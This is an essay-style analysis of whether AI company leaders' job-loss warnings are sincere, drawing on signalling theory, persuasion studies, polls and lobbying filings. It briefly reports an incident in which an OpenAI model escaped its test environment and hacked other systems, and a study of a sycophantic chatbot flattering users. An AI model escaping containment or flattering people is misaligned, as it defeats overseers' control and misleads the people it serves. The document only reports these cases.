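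When outsiders reward warnings, they can speed up the race without making the warnings any less accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 60 percent of the laboratories with such proof are ahead, and that the competitor speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the sender is ahead is at least 40 percent. Being chased does 2 units of harm to a leading laboratory and 1 to a lagging one. If publishing brings the laboratory 1.4 units of benefit, the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings. If a subsidy raises that benefit to 2.1, laboratories publish 50 percent more warnings, and the competitor speeds up after three quarters of them. Its estimate of the chance that the sender is ahead stays at 40 percent, so someone who studied only the published warnings would find them as accurate as before and would not notice that the race had sped up.

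Ding reaches a conclusion similar to the comparison of G, C and V. If a laboratory's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its willingness to publish shows that the benefit to safety outweighs the extra danger from a faster race. If it also earns money or praise for publishing, its willingness no longer shows this. The same problem arises when a leader would be rewarded for warning, even if nobody can prove that he warns for the reward, because he might have warned without the better reason.

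### Where the job-loss warnings fall

Most of the warnings since 2025 came in interviews, essays and podcasts, and by these standards they are close to cheap talk. The companies paid nothing to make them, and a leader risked the same public anger whether or not he believed his forecast. The warnings still have some value, because a speaker with a moderate bias can still convey that he expects large effects.

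Any cost to the speaker is mainly to his reputation. Spence left reputation out of his model because job applicants appear in the market too rarely to build one, but he noted that more prominent people can. A chief executive speaks in public every few weeks and wants people to believe him on other subjects. A precise forecast with a deadline, like Amodei's, is a little closer to a costly signal than a vague one, because a leader who thought it was false would expect to be exposed when the deadline passed and to lose more of that trust.

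A speaker risks less if they can avoid being held to a warning. Amodei's "could" lets him say he never made a firm prediction, and Suleyman will lose nothing when his deadline passes if listeners accept his later account of what he meant. Damage to reputation also comes slowly. A company that sells its shares in 2026 will have the money long before anyone can check a forecast for 2030.

To place a warning more exactly, one would need to know whether the leader expected it to lose the company money overall. The companies' growth is weak evidence that their warnings haven't lost them money. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that AI laboratories have spent years describing their technology as potentially very dangerous while their business has grown enormously. That growth rules out a crippling loss, but the companies might have grown faster, or more slowly,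 if their leaders had said nothing. Reactions from buyers, investors and the public can help estimate a warning's effect, but a leader's sincerity depends on the effect he expected.

It would also help to know what else he could have done. If he turned down a wager or a binding commitment that his company could easily afford and that would have cost someone who doubted the warning more, his choice to only talk counts somewhat against him, unless his lawyers or his board prevented him from doing more. The most useful evidence would be the company's internal plans from before the warning. If he expected half of entry-level office jobs to disappear by 2030, he would presumably have allowed for that in the company's sales forecasts, its own hiring and its estimates of future taxes. Plans that assumed its customers would keep their junior staff would be hard to reconcile with what he told Axios.

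## How buyers, investors and the public respond to warnings

A warning can hurt or help the speaker's company, depending on how listeners react. Experiments on comparable speakers go back to the 1960s, and since 2024 researchers have also tested warnings about AI.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people arguments about law enforcement that supposedly came from a criminal. He convinced hardly anyone when he argued for weaker law enforcement but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger enforcement, according to a chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly. Readers couldn't see how he would benefit from stronger enforcement, so they assumed he meant what he said.

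This applies to a chief executive only if listeners believe he has nothing to gain. The criminal had no product, and stricter courts could only hurt him. Managers who announce that their profits will fall are a closer comparison. People then find them more credible, at least for a while, according to research cited in Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. But a forecast of job losses among its customers' staff may not be bad for a company in the way that a forecast of lower profits plainly is. Amodei probably gains trust this way mainly among people who see his forecast as an admission.

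### Warnings that raise sales

Warnings can also help sell what they warn about. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) reports four small experiments in Israel. In one, 71 smokers saw an advertisement for a new cigarette brand, which included a health warning for half of them. They could then buy packs for $2 each, which would arrive either within a day or three months later. In another, 74 women saw an advertisement for an artificial sweetener and could order it at once or two weeks later.

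| Product and timing | Average bought after an advertisement with a warning | Average bought after one without |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivery within a day | 0.75 packs | 3.00 packs |
| Cigarettes, delivery in three months | 5.16 packs | 0.87 packs |
| Sweetener, ordered at once | 0.33 packages | 5.50 packages |
| Sweetener, ordered two weeks later | 2.92 packages | 0.80 packages |

The researchers' explanation is that a warning frightens buyers but also makes the advertisement look honest, and the fright fades sooner. In another experiment, 76 men rated the trustworthiness of an advertisement for a hair-loss drug on a scale of 1 to 7. Straight after they saw it, the ratings were about the same with and without a warning. Two weeks later, the version with the warning scored 4.88 and the version without it scored 3.35. Marketing professors who saw the cigarette advertisement predicted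 the opposite, that people would like the brand less as time passed. If professionals don't foresee the effect, an AI company's leader may well benefit from it without having planned to.

A typical group in these experiments had fewer than 20 people, so a few heavy buyers could move the averages a long way. Several of the differences only just reached statistical significance. The experiments also fit job loss poorly. A smoker who reads a health warning may get cancer, but an employer who hears that software will replace junior staff won't be the one out of work. The frightening half of the effect hardly applies to that employer, so there is little fear to fade.

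Amodei's warnings could still produce this gain in trust because he tends to describe benefits and harms together, as he did when he imagined a world with a cure for cancer and a fifth of people out of work. However, most of Steinhart's participants didn't believe that the company had chosen to give its warning, whereas an AI leader has clearly chosen to give his. Listeners might trust him more for volunteering it, or they might wonder about his motives.

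A warning can lower people's opinion of a product without much reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence (2026)* describes an experiment in which people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the system was sycophantic. They trusted its moral judgment less than people who saw no banner, by 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a random person who saw the banner would be less trusting than a random person who didn't about 55 times in 100. They were also slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again, but the banner had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. A banner saying only that the system was an AI did not significantly change people's opinion of it.

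### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Amodei has acknowledged that he sells what he warns about, but the best-known experiment on such disclosures suggests that this may not help his listeners adjust for his conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University play one of two roles. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average, after seeing them briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high.

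| What earned the adviser more | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Average guess | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an accurate guess | yes | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| a high guess | no | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| a high guess | yes | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. The researchers suggest that advisers expected their advice to be discounted and raised their figures to compensate, and that they felt less guilty because the estimators had been warned. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough. They took off about $4 more than the honest group did, from advice that was nearly $8 higher. The average guess in the last row is close to the true value only because students generally underestimated the coins. Individual guesses were further off than in the other groups, and these estimators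 earned the least.

The thesis also describes a larger version of the experiment, with 261 people, that used the sale prices of four local houses. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden reason to push the price up suggested $236,000, and those whose reason was disclosed suggested $255,000.

In Sobel and Crawford's model, listeners who know a speaker's bias subtract all of it, whereas these students subtracted about half. Cain reports an unpublished experiment that suggests one reason. Students guessed facts such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested figure of either 422 million or 141 million. Some had read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and this disclosure made no significant difference. Someone who dismisses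 Amodei's forecast as advertising may still start from 20 percent when estimating future unemployment.

Unlike a student giving advice about a jar of coins in an experiment, a chief executive faces rivals who contradict him in public, journalists who keep a record of what he said, and an audience he must address again. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that laboratory experiments on disclosure have produced conflicting results, and that some suggest feedback, penalties and professional norms soften its bad effects. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The public has no such clear evidence about AI leaders, so Amodei's openness about his interests is a poor reason to stop adjusting for them.

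### Experiments on warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the closest test of the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant read either no headlines or five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits.

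Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction argument predicts, but the effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. Participants worried most about immediate problems throughout, including job losses.

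This is good evidence of what individual readers care about after seeing a few headlines, but it doesn't settle whether years of such talk have changed what legislators spend their time on.

Forecasts of job loss that include a date do little to change people's views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarises a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, and a fourth group read no date. Only the group given 2060 became significantly more worried about losing work, perhaps because the nearer dates seemed less believable. None of the dates changed support for retraining or a basic income much.

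That is discouraging for a leader who hopes to "jolt people awake". It also makes any single speech by Amodei less likely to do much to turn the public against AI. Both conclusions would be stronger if the experiment had used a named person whom participants had often seen in the news.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* as campaigners who want the public to press for regulation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children mobilised them most, and extinction least. So job loss would be an odd subject for a company's leader to choose if the company wanted to avoid regulation.

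Few studies have varied who gives the warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August whose participants registered their reactions to a script as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the three men's warnings with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems, including the AI-hosting site Hugging Face. Participants found this much more persuasive, and many were horrified.

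The firm also changed other parts of the script and did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Still, the July result suggests that people don't automatically believe a warning from an insider. The executives' warnings sounded like conjecture to the conservatives.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) comes from an experiment in China that showed 635 adults a mock social media post about a risk from AI, randomly attributed to an AI company, scientists, the government, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system. The dataset contains their ratings of the post's credibility and their trust in AI before and after reading it, but the accompanying description gives only the design, not the results. A direct test of the job warnings would attribute one forecast, with the same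 figures, to Amodei, to a labour economist and to a company that buys AI. It would measure both belief in the forecast and willingness to buy AI, because the same speaker can raise one and lower the other.

### What the polls can and can't show

Americans have become more worried about AI, but most of the change came before the recent job warnings. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 52 percent said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). That share rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by 2023, two years before Amodei spoke to Axios.

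Adults under 30 are the exception. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026. The share of all adults who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. Among those under 30, it rose from 61 to 73 percent.

The people whose views changed most are the ones the forecasts are about. Their views may have changed because they heard the warnings, or because they applied for entry-level jobs when employers were hiring fewer people their age. Both probably contributed, but a survey can't separate their effects.

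Trust in the companies is low. In a larger Pew survey in February 2026, 59 percent lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly and 67 percent lacked confidence in the government to regulate it (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026). In the same survey, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Yet 49 percent used chatbots, compared with 33 percent in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. Public dislike has so far not kept people from using chatbots, much as the banner about flattery lowered trust more than it lowered influence.

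Public dislike of AI hurts companies more when it reaches politics. An NBC News poll of 1,000 voters found that 26 percent had a positive view of AI and 46 percent a negative one. *AI CEOs are scaring America* (Axios, 2026) reports that several heads of AI companies privately feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. The hostility is most concrete around data centres, which developers need to train and run their models. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by August, political strategists were writing memos about the backlash against data centres, and financiers had to consider what public hatred of AI might cost.

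Residents object to data centres for reasons unrelated to Amodei, such as having to live next to one, so leaders can't expect to end the objections by no longer talking about job loss. Positive messages don't seem to work either. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about better health, more food and a growing economy, and participants did not believe many of its promises.

### Investors and employers

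Share prices would be the best measure of how investors react, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded when its leaders gave most of their warnings. Private investors were evidently not scared off. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026, shortly after *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared. But those investors had also seen its sales grow very fast, which is reason enough to invest.

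Other companies' share prices give an indirect measure of how investors respond to warnings. In early February 2026, shares in several software companies and legal publishers fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude do legal and other office work. Amodei's forecast had been public for eight months by then, so investors apparently learned more from the product than from the prediction. A company that wants to impress the stock market with its power can do so better by releasing products than by frightening the public.

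Investors have sometimes rewarded employers for blaming layoffs on AI. When the payments company Block announced in late February that it was cutting about 4,000 jobs and cited AI, its shares jumped, though it published its quarterly results at the same time. Coinbase, Pinterest and Shopify have also linked restructuring to AI. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that layoffs can offset the high cost of AI and that AI is becoming the convenient explanation for any staff cut. Meta dismissed nearly 8,000 people in a year for which it had planned at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI. Layoffs that pay for AI are an effect of AI on jobs, but they aren't evidence that the software can do the work of those who left.

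Such announcements help AI developers, accurate or not, because they suggest to other employers that the software works. Many employers were already anxious. Before Amodei's first warning, Fortune (2025) reported a Harris Poll of 500 chief executives in Europe and the United States, in which 74 percent said they could lose their jobs within two years if they didn't deliver measurable gains from AI. Dataiku, which commissioned the poll, sells AI software and stood to benefit from that result.

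Buyers who are anxious about AI still consider what it costs. In May 2026 Uber's chief operating officer said that the cost of AI was getting harder to justify, after the company's technology chief had used up the year's budget. Microsoft was giving up some of its licences for Anthropic's coding tool. When customers behave like this, exaggeration is less profitable, and that is the condition under which a warning given to employers and regulators at once can be informative. Finance chiefs weren't planning for mass replacement of workers. In a March survey reported by Fortune (2026), small firms planned to hire more technical staff and larger ones planned to keep the number steady, although the survey covered only the short term.

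### One company's gain and the industry's loss

The benefits of a warning go mostly to the company whose leader gives it, while every developer shares the cost of public hostility. Suppose a warning brings the speaker's company $1 billion in sales and investment, but costs the whole industry $3 billion through delayed data centres and new taxes. If developers bear that cost in proportion to their size, a company that makes up a fifth of the industry loses $600 million and comes out $400 million ahead, while its competitors lose $2.4 billion. With these figures, the speaker's company would gain as long as it made up less than a third of the industry, even though the industry as a whole would lose $2 billion.

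This weakens the popular argument that no one would frighten the public about his own industry unless he meant it. It also explains why competitors object so strongly. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences, as Fortune (2026) reports. Zuckerberg wrote in August that it was surprising to find so much "doom" in what AI developers say. Competitors would complain like this if Amodei's warnings mainly benefited Anthropic and harmed the rest of the industry, but they would also complain if he were sincere and right.

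How much public hostility to AI hurts Anthropic depends on the form it takes. In February 2026, 44 percent of American adults used ChatGPT, 24 percent used Google's Gemini and 14 percent used Meta AI, but only 6 percent used Claude. If frightened consumers gave up chatbots, OpenAI, Google and Meta would lose far more users than Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses. A tax on AI or a shortage of data centres would hurt Anthropic much more than losing consumers would.

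AI companies' advertising suggests that they don't expect consumers to enjoy hearing about job loss. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies may be keeping their alarming message for investors and employers, but the ads are equally consistent with a leader who says what he thinks in interviews while his marketing department sells the product.

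Timing makes the later warnings somewhat better evidence of sincerity than the earlier ones. In May 2025 Amodei could have underestimated how the public would react, or expected the reaction to hurt other companies most. By June 2026, when he repeated his figures on ABC News, the polls were public, executives were discussing the danger of a ban, and Anthropic had become a much larger part of the industry that a backlash would hurt. Altman, whose company has the most users to lose, had changed his message a few weeks before. Amodei also had more to gain from being heard as his company grew, so the warning may still have benefited him overall, but by then he must have known that it could hurt his company.

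## Comparing warnings with lobbying and political spending

An AI company leader who expects half of all entry-level office jobs to disappear within five years should want governments to prepare for it. His company also pays lobbyists, and US law requires it to disclose some of their work. His warning starts to look like publicity if the company uses its influence for something else, but he probably means it if the company lobbies for help for workers at its own expense.

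A reader can compare a company's warnings with its lobbying disclosures, endorsements of bills, political donations and policy papers. The first step is to restate each item as a plain request, such as "the government should top up the wages of people who have to take a worse job". The next is to ask when payment would start and who would pay: the company, its rivals, the employers who buy its software, or taxpayers. A company that supports a tax due to start at 10 percent unemployment gives up very little if it privately expects unemployment to stay at 4 percent.

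A request is good evidence of sincerity if it would cost the company a lot, and soon, without costing its rivals even more. If only taxpayers would pay, the request is hardly evidence, since a company can propose spending public money whatever it believes. If rivals would pay much more than the company, regulatory capture becomes a serious possibility. Two people should code the requests separately, so that one person's opinion of the company doesn't decide the result.

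### Reading a lobbying disclosure

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby Congress or federal agencies to file quarterly reports. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, is very short. It gives the company's total spending ($890,000), the names of its four lobbyists, the subjects they raised (artificial intelligence, cloud computing, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy) and the parts of government they contacted. The parts of government listed include the Department of Labor, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI talked to the department about job losses or something else.

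The lobbying disclosure form doesn't show which side a company took, so a company that lobbied to pass a bill would fill it in the same way as one that lobbied to kill it. Companies also don't have to reveal which legislators they met or how they divided the money between subjects. The reported total is an estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, and companies can choose between three legal definitions of lobbying, so small differences between totals mean little. The total mostly excludes spending on advertising, think tanks and election campaigns.

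Companies can also keep some direct lobbying out of the figures. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes how Google moved its in-house lobbyists into a subsidiary in early 2020, which removed its executives' lobbying from its reports. A company that files this way can send its chief executive to see a senator about unemployment without reporting the cost.

Outside lobbying firms file their own reports, which sometimes give more detail than the company's. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI paid the firm Akin Gump $80,000 to lobby on AI legislation, data centres, and "AI and workforce development", according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government. OpenAI's own report for that quarter had no entry on the workforce, so anyone who read only that report would have missed the lobbying on that subject.

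These gaps also make industry totals rough. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) looked for every instance in which a lobbyist reported working on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. Neither could determine how much of a contract covering ten subjects went to AI, let alone to AI and jobs.

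### Jobs in the companies' filings

The table shows each company's federal lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars, and its jobs-related entries from one or both quarters. Most of the spending figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | January to March | April to June | Entries about jobs |
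|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.08 | 5.99 | a commission on the future economy; visas for high-tech workers |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 | "future of work"; 22 bills on the workforce and training |
| Microsoft | 2.39 | 2.69 | no bill on AI and jobs |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | AI's effect on work and the economy; labour statistics; three bills |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.2 | none in its own reports |

Anthropic had spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, before Amodei's first warning. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) listed 16 matters under its main heading. Three touched on jobs: a general entry on AI, the workforce and the economy, a bill to set up an Economy of the Future Commission, and the federal budget, including money for the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If Anthropic had divided that quarter's spending equally among the 16, the three would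 have received less than $300,000 in total. The true figure may be much lower, because several of the entries concern the company's dispute at the time with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

The entry on labour statistics is small but informative. Better statistics would not help Anthropic sell anything, and they would make it easier to tell if Amodei's forecast was wrong. He had also asked governments for them publicly, so here the private request matches the public one. But taxpayers would pay for the statistics, and the company didn't mention them in its report for the following quarter.

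That report, Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, has a separate section on labour for the first time that year. Five of the company's seven lobbyists worked on labour issues, and they contacted both houses of Congress and the White House, but not the Department of Labor. The section covers the commission and two bills on measuring AI's effect on jobs. Jobs still made up only four of the 25 entries under the main heading. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take models offline, which gave the company a more urgent reason to lobby than jobs.

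Google's leaders have made no forecast like Amodei's, yet Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter covers far more bills about work, including bills on apprenticeships, college grants, digital skills and AI training for small businesses. Google had publicly endorsed 14 such bills in April, according to PPC Land's *Google backs 14 bipartisan bills to shield US workers* (2026). One would give businesses a tax credit for 30 percent of what they spend training staff to use AI. Google sells AI to businesses and offers its own AI course, so taxpayers would pay part of the cost of preparing its customers. The number of bills a company supports is therefore a poor measure of how worried it is.

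Suleyman, who runs a division of Microsoft, forecast that AI would fully automate most computer-based office tasks by August 2027. The labour section of Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists only competition policy and a bill on app stores, which appear there because the official heading for labour also covers antitrust. The report's entries on AI legislation are broad enough to cover jobs, and the company did contact the Department of Labor. But the report names no bill about AI and employment, although it lists topics as specific as high-speed rail in the Pacific Northwest and undersea cables. Because Suleyman runs only one division, this is better evidence that Microsoft doesn't act on his forecast than that he doesn't believe it.

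Meta has spent more on lobbying than any of the others. The issues in its first-quarter report, as reproduced by Quiver Quantitative (2026), are mostly children's safety, privacy, content and trade. The job-related issues are the same commission that Anthropic and Google listed, and visas for skilled foreign workers. Google and Microsoft also lobbied on skilled immigration. A company that expected software to replace most of its engineers within a year or two would have less reason to want more of them from abroad, so this lobbying fits poorly with Zuckerberg's January 2025 prediction. The inference is weak, since the companies may want visas mainly for a few hundred top researchers.

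Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic at $3.17 million for that quarter and Nvidia below Anthropic's $1.97 million, a total of at most about $5.1 million. POGO probably counted extra spending, perhaps fees that outside firms report separately. The rise is likely to be real, but readers should not compare totals compiled by different organisations.

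Nvidia deserves the same scrutiny, since Huang accuses others of hidden motives. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025, while the government was blocking it from selling its most advanced chips to China. The restriction was costing the company an estimated $50 billion in sales. President Trump relaxed it in July and lifted it in December. Huang's public message that AI is safe and good for employment fits a company that wants fewer limits on its sales, though he may well believe it.

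### Two bills on counting lost jobs

In November 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. They cited Amodei's forecast as one reason for the bill, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*. His warning therefore helped produce a bill that would put a new duty on his company's customers.

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would report how many people they had laid off because AI had taken over the work, how many they had hired because of AI, how many vacated posts they had decided not to refill, and how many people they were retraining. The department would publish the data. Private companies, which included Anthropic and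 OpenAI when senators introduced the bill, would have to report only if the department decided to include them.

The bill would record only part of what Amodei predicts. In the scenario he gave Axios, employers first stop opening new jobs, but the bill counts only jobs that someone held in the previous quarter. Employers would also decide which changes are "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill doesn't define, and it sets no penalty for a false report. An employer that wants to impress investors could blame AI for an ordinary layoff, while one that fears bad publicity could blame something else for a layoff caused by AI.

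Supporting the bill would be fairly good evidence that a company selling AI believes its own warnings. Its customers would have to file and publish reports on the workers they had replaced with AI, which would be troublesome and embarrassing, and some might buy less. The reports would also gradually show whether the company's forecast was right, so a company that doubted its forecast would risk being proved wrong. But a company could also have a commercial reason to support the bill, because official figures showing that AI had replaced 300,000 workers would be excellent advertising.

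The companies' filings don't show whether they support the bill. Anthropic listed it in the second quarter of 2026 but not in the first, and the form does not record whether the company was for or against it. The bill is not among those Google endorsed in April or those in the labour section of its second-quarter report. Microsoft's second-quarter report and Meta's first-quarter list don't include it, and OpenAI's reports name no bills. Companies sometimes stay silent because they haven't studied a bill, so silence is weak evidence of opposition. But Anthropic clearly has studied this one, and its leader's forecast is among the reasons for the bill, so a public position from Anthropic would be more useful than one from the others.

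Companies have been much more willing to support the Workforce Transparency Act, which Warner introduced with the Republican Ted Budd in 2026. It would set up a federal system for sharing and publishing data on how people use AI at work. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have endorsed it, along with a software trade association and Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who led the payroll study of young workers.

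The four companies' leaders disagree widely about jobs, yet all four companies endorsed the bill, so the endorsement doesn't show which of them is sincerely worried. Signalling theorists call this pooling. The bill would require little of the companies, because developers already collect such data and the summary emphasises that the sharing would be secure and protected. According to the summary, AI is for now "primarily changing the nature of jobs rather than directly eliminating jobs", which is a milder view than Amodei's. Anthropic isn't contradicting itself, because a company can support a bill without agreeing with every line of its summary, and Amodei's forecast is about the future. But its endorsement is no evidence that the company expects mass unemployment.

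Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework asked for reporting requirements on AI laboratories and firms, "including Anthropic", and recommended concentrating on things that can be observed directly, such as how much a firm uses AI and how productive its workers are. Anthropic has a respectable reason to prefer these measures, because they would be harder to distort than an employer's opinion about why it laid someone off. Its support for compulsory reporting is real, and the requirements would burden the company, but the version it proposed would also be less embarrassing for its customers than reporting the reasons for layoffs.

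### Anthropic's requests at 5, 10 and record unemployment

The same framework sets out what Anthropic wants the US government to do if AI disrupts the labour market, in three tiers that depend mainly on the unemployment rate. These are the most detailed requests on jobs from any company whose leader has given a warning, so they best show who would pay.

The first tier assumes unemployment of about 5 percent, which looks normal, but with many people changing jobs. The main proposal is to give every American an investment account. The federal government already creates accounts for newborn children. Anthropic would extend them first to young people entering work and to workers in jobs that AI threatens, let holders spend the money on retraining or moving, and allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies. It also asks for wage insurance, tax credits for firms that retrain workers instead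 of dismissing them, training grants, and easier entry into licensed occupations.

Taxpayers would pay for nearly all of this. Employers would gain from the tax credits, and AI companies would gain a little if millions of government-backed accounts bought their shares. The company admits that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon, because savings take years to grow.

In the second tier, at about 10 percent, Anthropic wants unemployment benefits to be extended automatically, without waiting for Congress, and it wants monthly payments for people who have used up those benefits or can't find a first job. It would also support regulations and incentives that make firms replace workers more slowly, even though these would limit its own business. It wants them to apply to every firm, because any firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

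A sincere company would insist that any slowdown apply to its rivals too. If Anthropic refused to sell software that replaces junior analysts, employers would buy it from OpenAI or Google, and the analysts would lose their jobs anyway. The condition is also convenient, because it excuses the company from doing anything until governments act, and a rule that slows everybody equally tends to preserve the position of whoever is ahead. Rivals that agreed to hold back sales could be breaking competition law, so a uniform slowdown would need a government to order or permit it.

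The third tier begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks". Anthropic discusses new taxes only in this tier, including a levy on AI use "measured by tokens, compute, or revenue", along with a basic income and public investment funds that own part of the AI industry. It calls these candidates for study and says it is not ready to advocate any of them. In May 2025 Amodei suggested a token tax of about 3 percent without an unemployment threshold, so the company's written position is weaker than his remark.

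The threshold is also very high. American unemployment reached nearly 15 percent for a month in 2020 and about 25 percent in the Great Depression. If the Depression counts, even the top of Amodei's range, 20 percent, would not reach the third tier or trigger the taxes on his company. The framework refers to levels "never before sustained", which would allow a lower threshold, since the 2020 peak was brief. Anthropic could remove the doubt by specifying a number.

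In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, whose ideas included a public wealth fund to give citizens a share of the growth from AI, taxes that fall more on capital and less on wages, and trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay. Several of the ideas would cost AI companies or employers money if governments adopted them. A year earlier, before Altman's darkest remarks about employment, OpenAI had given the White House a list of priorities that did not include jobs. OpenAI asked for federal law to override state AI laws, for permission to train AI on copyrighted material, and for help with infrastructure, according to the Revolving Door Project. A company lobbies harder for the priorities on that sort of list than for ideas in a discussion paper.

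The table codes the main requests about jobs.

| Request | Who supports it | Who would pay | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share data on AI at work | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | taxpayers, and companies a little | now |
| Tax credit for AI training | Google | taxpayers | now |
| Compulsory reports on AI use | Anthropic | developers and employers, a little | now |
| Investment accounts, wage insurance, credits for keeping staff | Anthropic | taxpayers | now |
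| Rules that slow the replacement of workers | Anthropic | developers and employers, a lot | at about 10 percent unemployment |
| Levy on AI use | Anthropic, as a possibility | developers and their customers, a lot | at record unemployment |

These requests would be expensive for Anthropic only if its forecast came true, so, like a promise to pay displaced workers, they are weak evidence that it expects mass unemployment. The company did say that it would help fund the measures it recommends, including some that private firms don't normally pay for, and that voluntary action can't replace rules for everyone. Lobbying now for a small levy on AI use, to pay for wage insurance at today's 4 percent unemployment, would be much stronger evidence. The levy would cost Anthropic money whether or not the forecast was right, and a company that cared only about profit would not ask for it.

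Even so, the framework is slight evidence that the warnings are sincere. A company that used job loss purely as advertising would have little reason to say in advance when governments should restrain its sales. Anyone can now hold Anthropic to that threshold if unemployment reaches 10 percent.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

Rules on dangerous models address a different worry from job loss, but they bind developers directly and companies have fought over them for years. A company's position on them is therefore a check on whether its policy requests match its warnings in general. Supporting such rules can benefit a company in at least two ways, even though it looks like a sacrifice.

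A rule may cost a company's competitors more than it costs the company. This can put large rivals at a disadvantage as well as start-ups. A large company that already runs the required safety tests would pay almost nothing extra, while a rival that doesn't would have to start running them.

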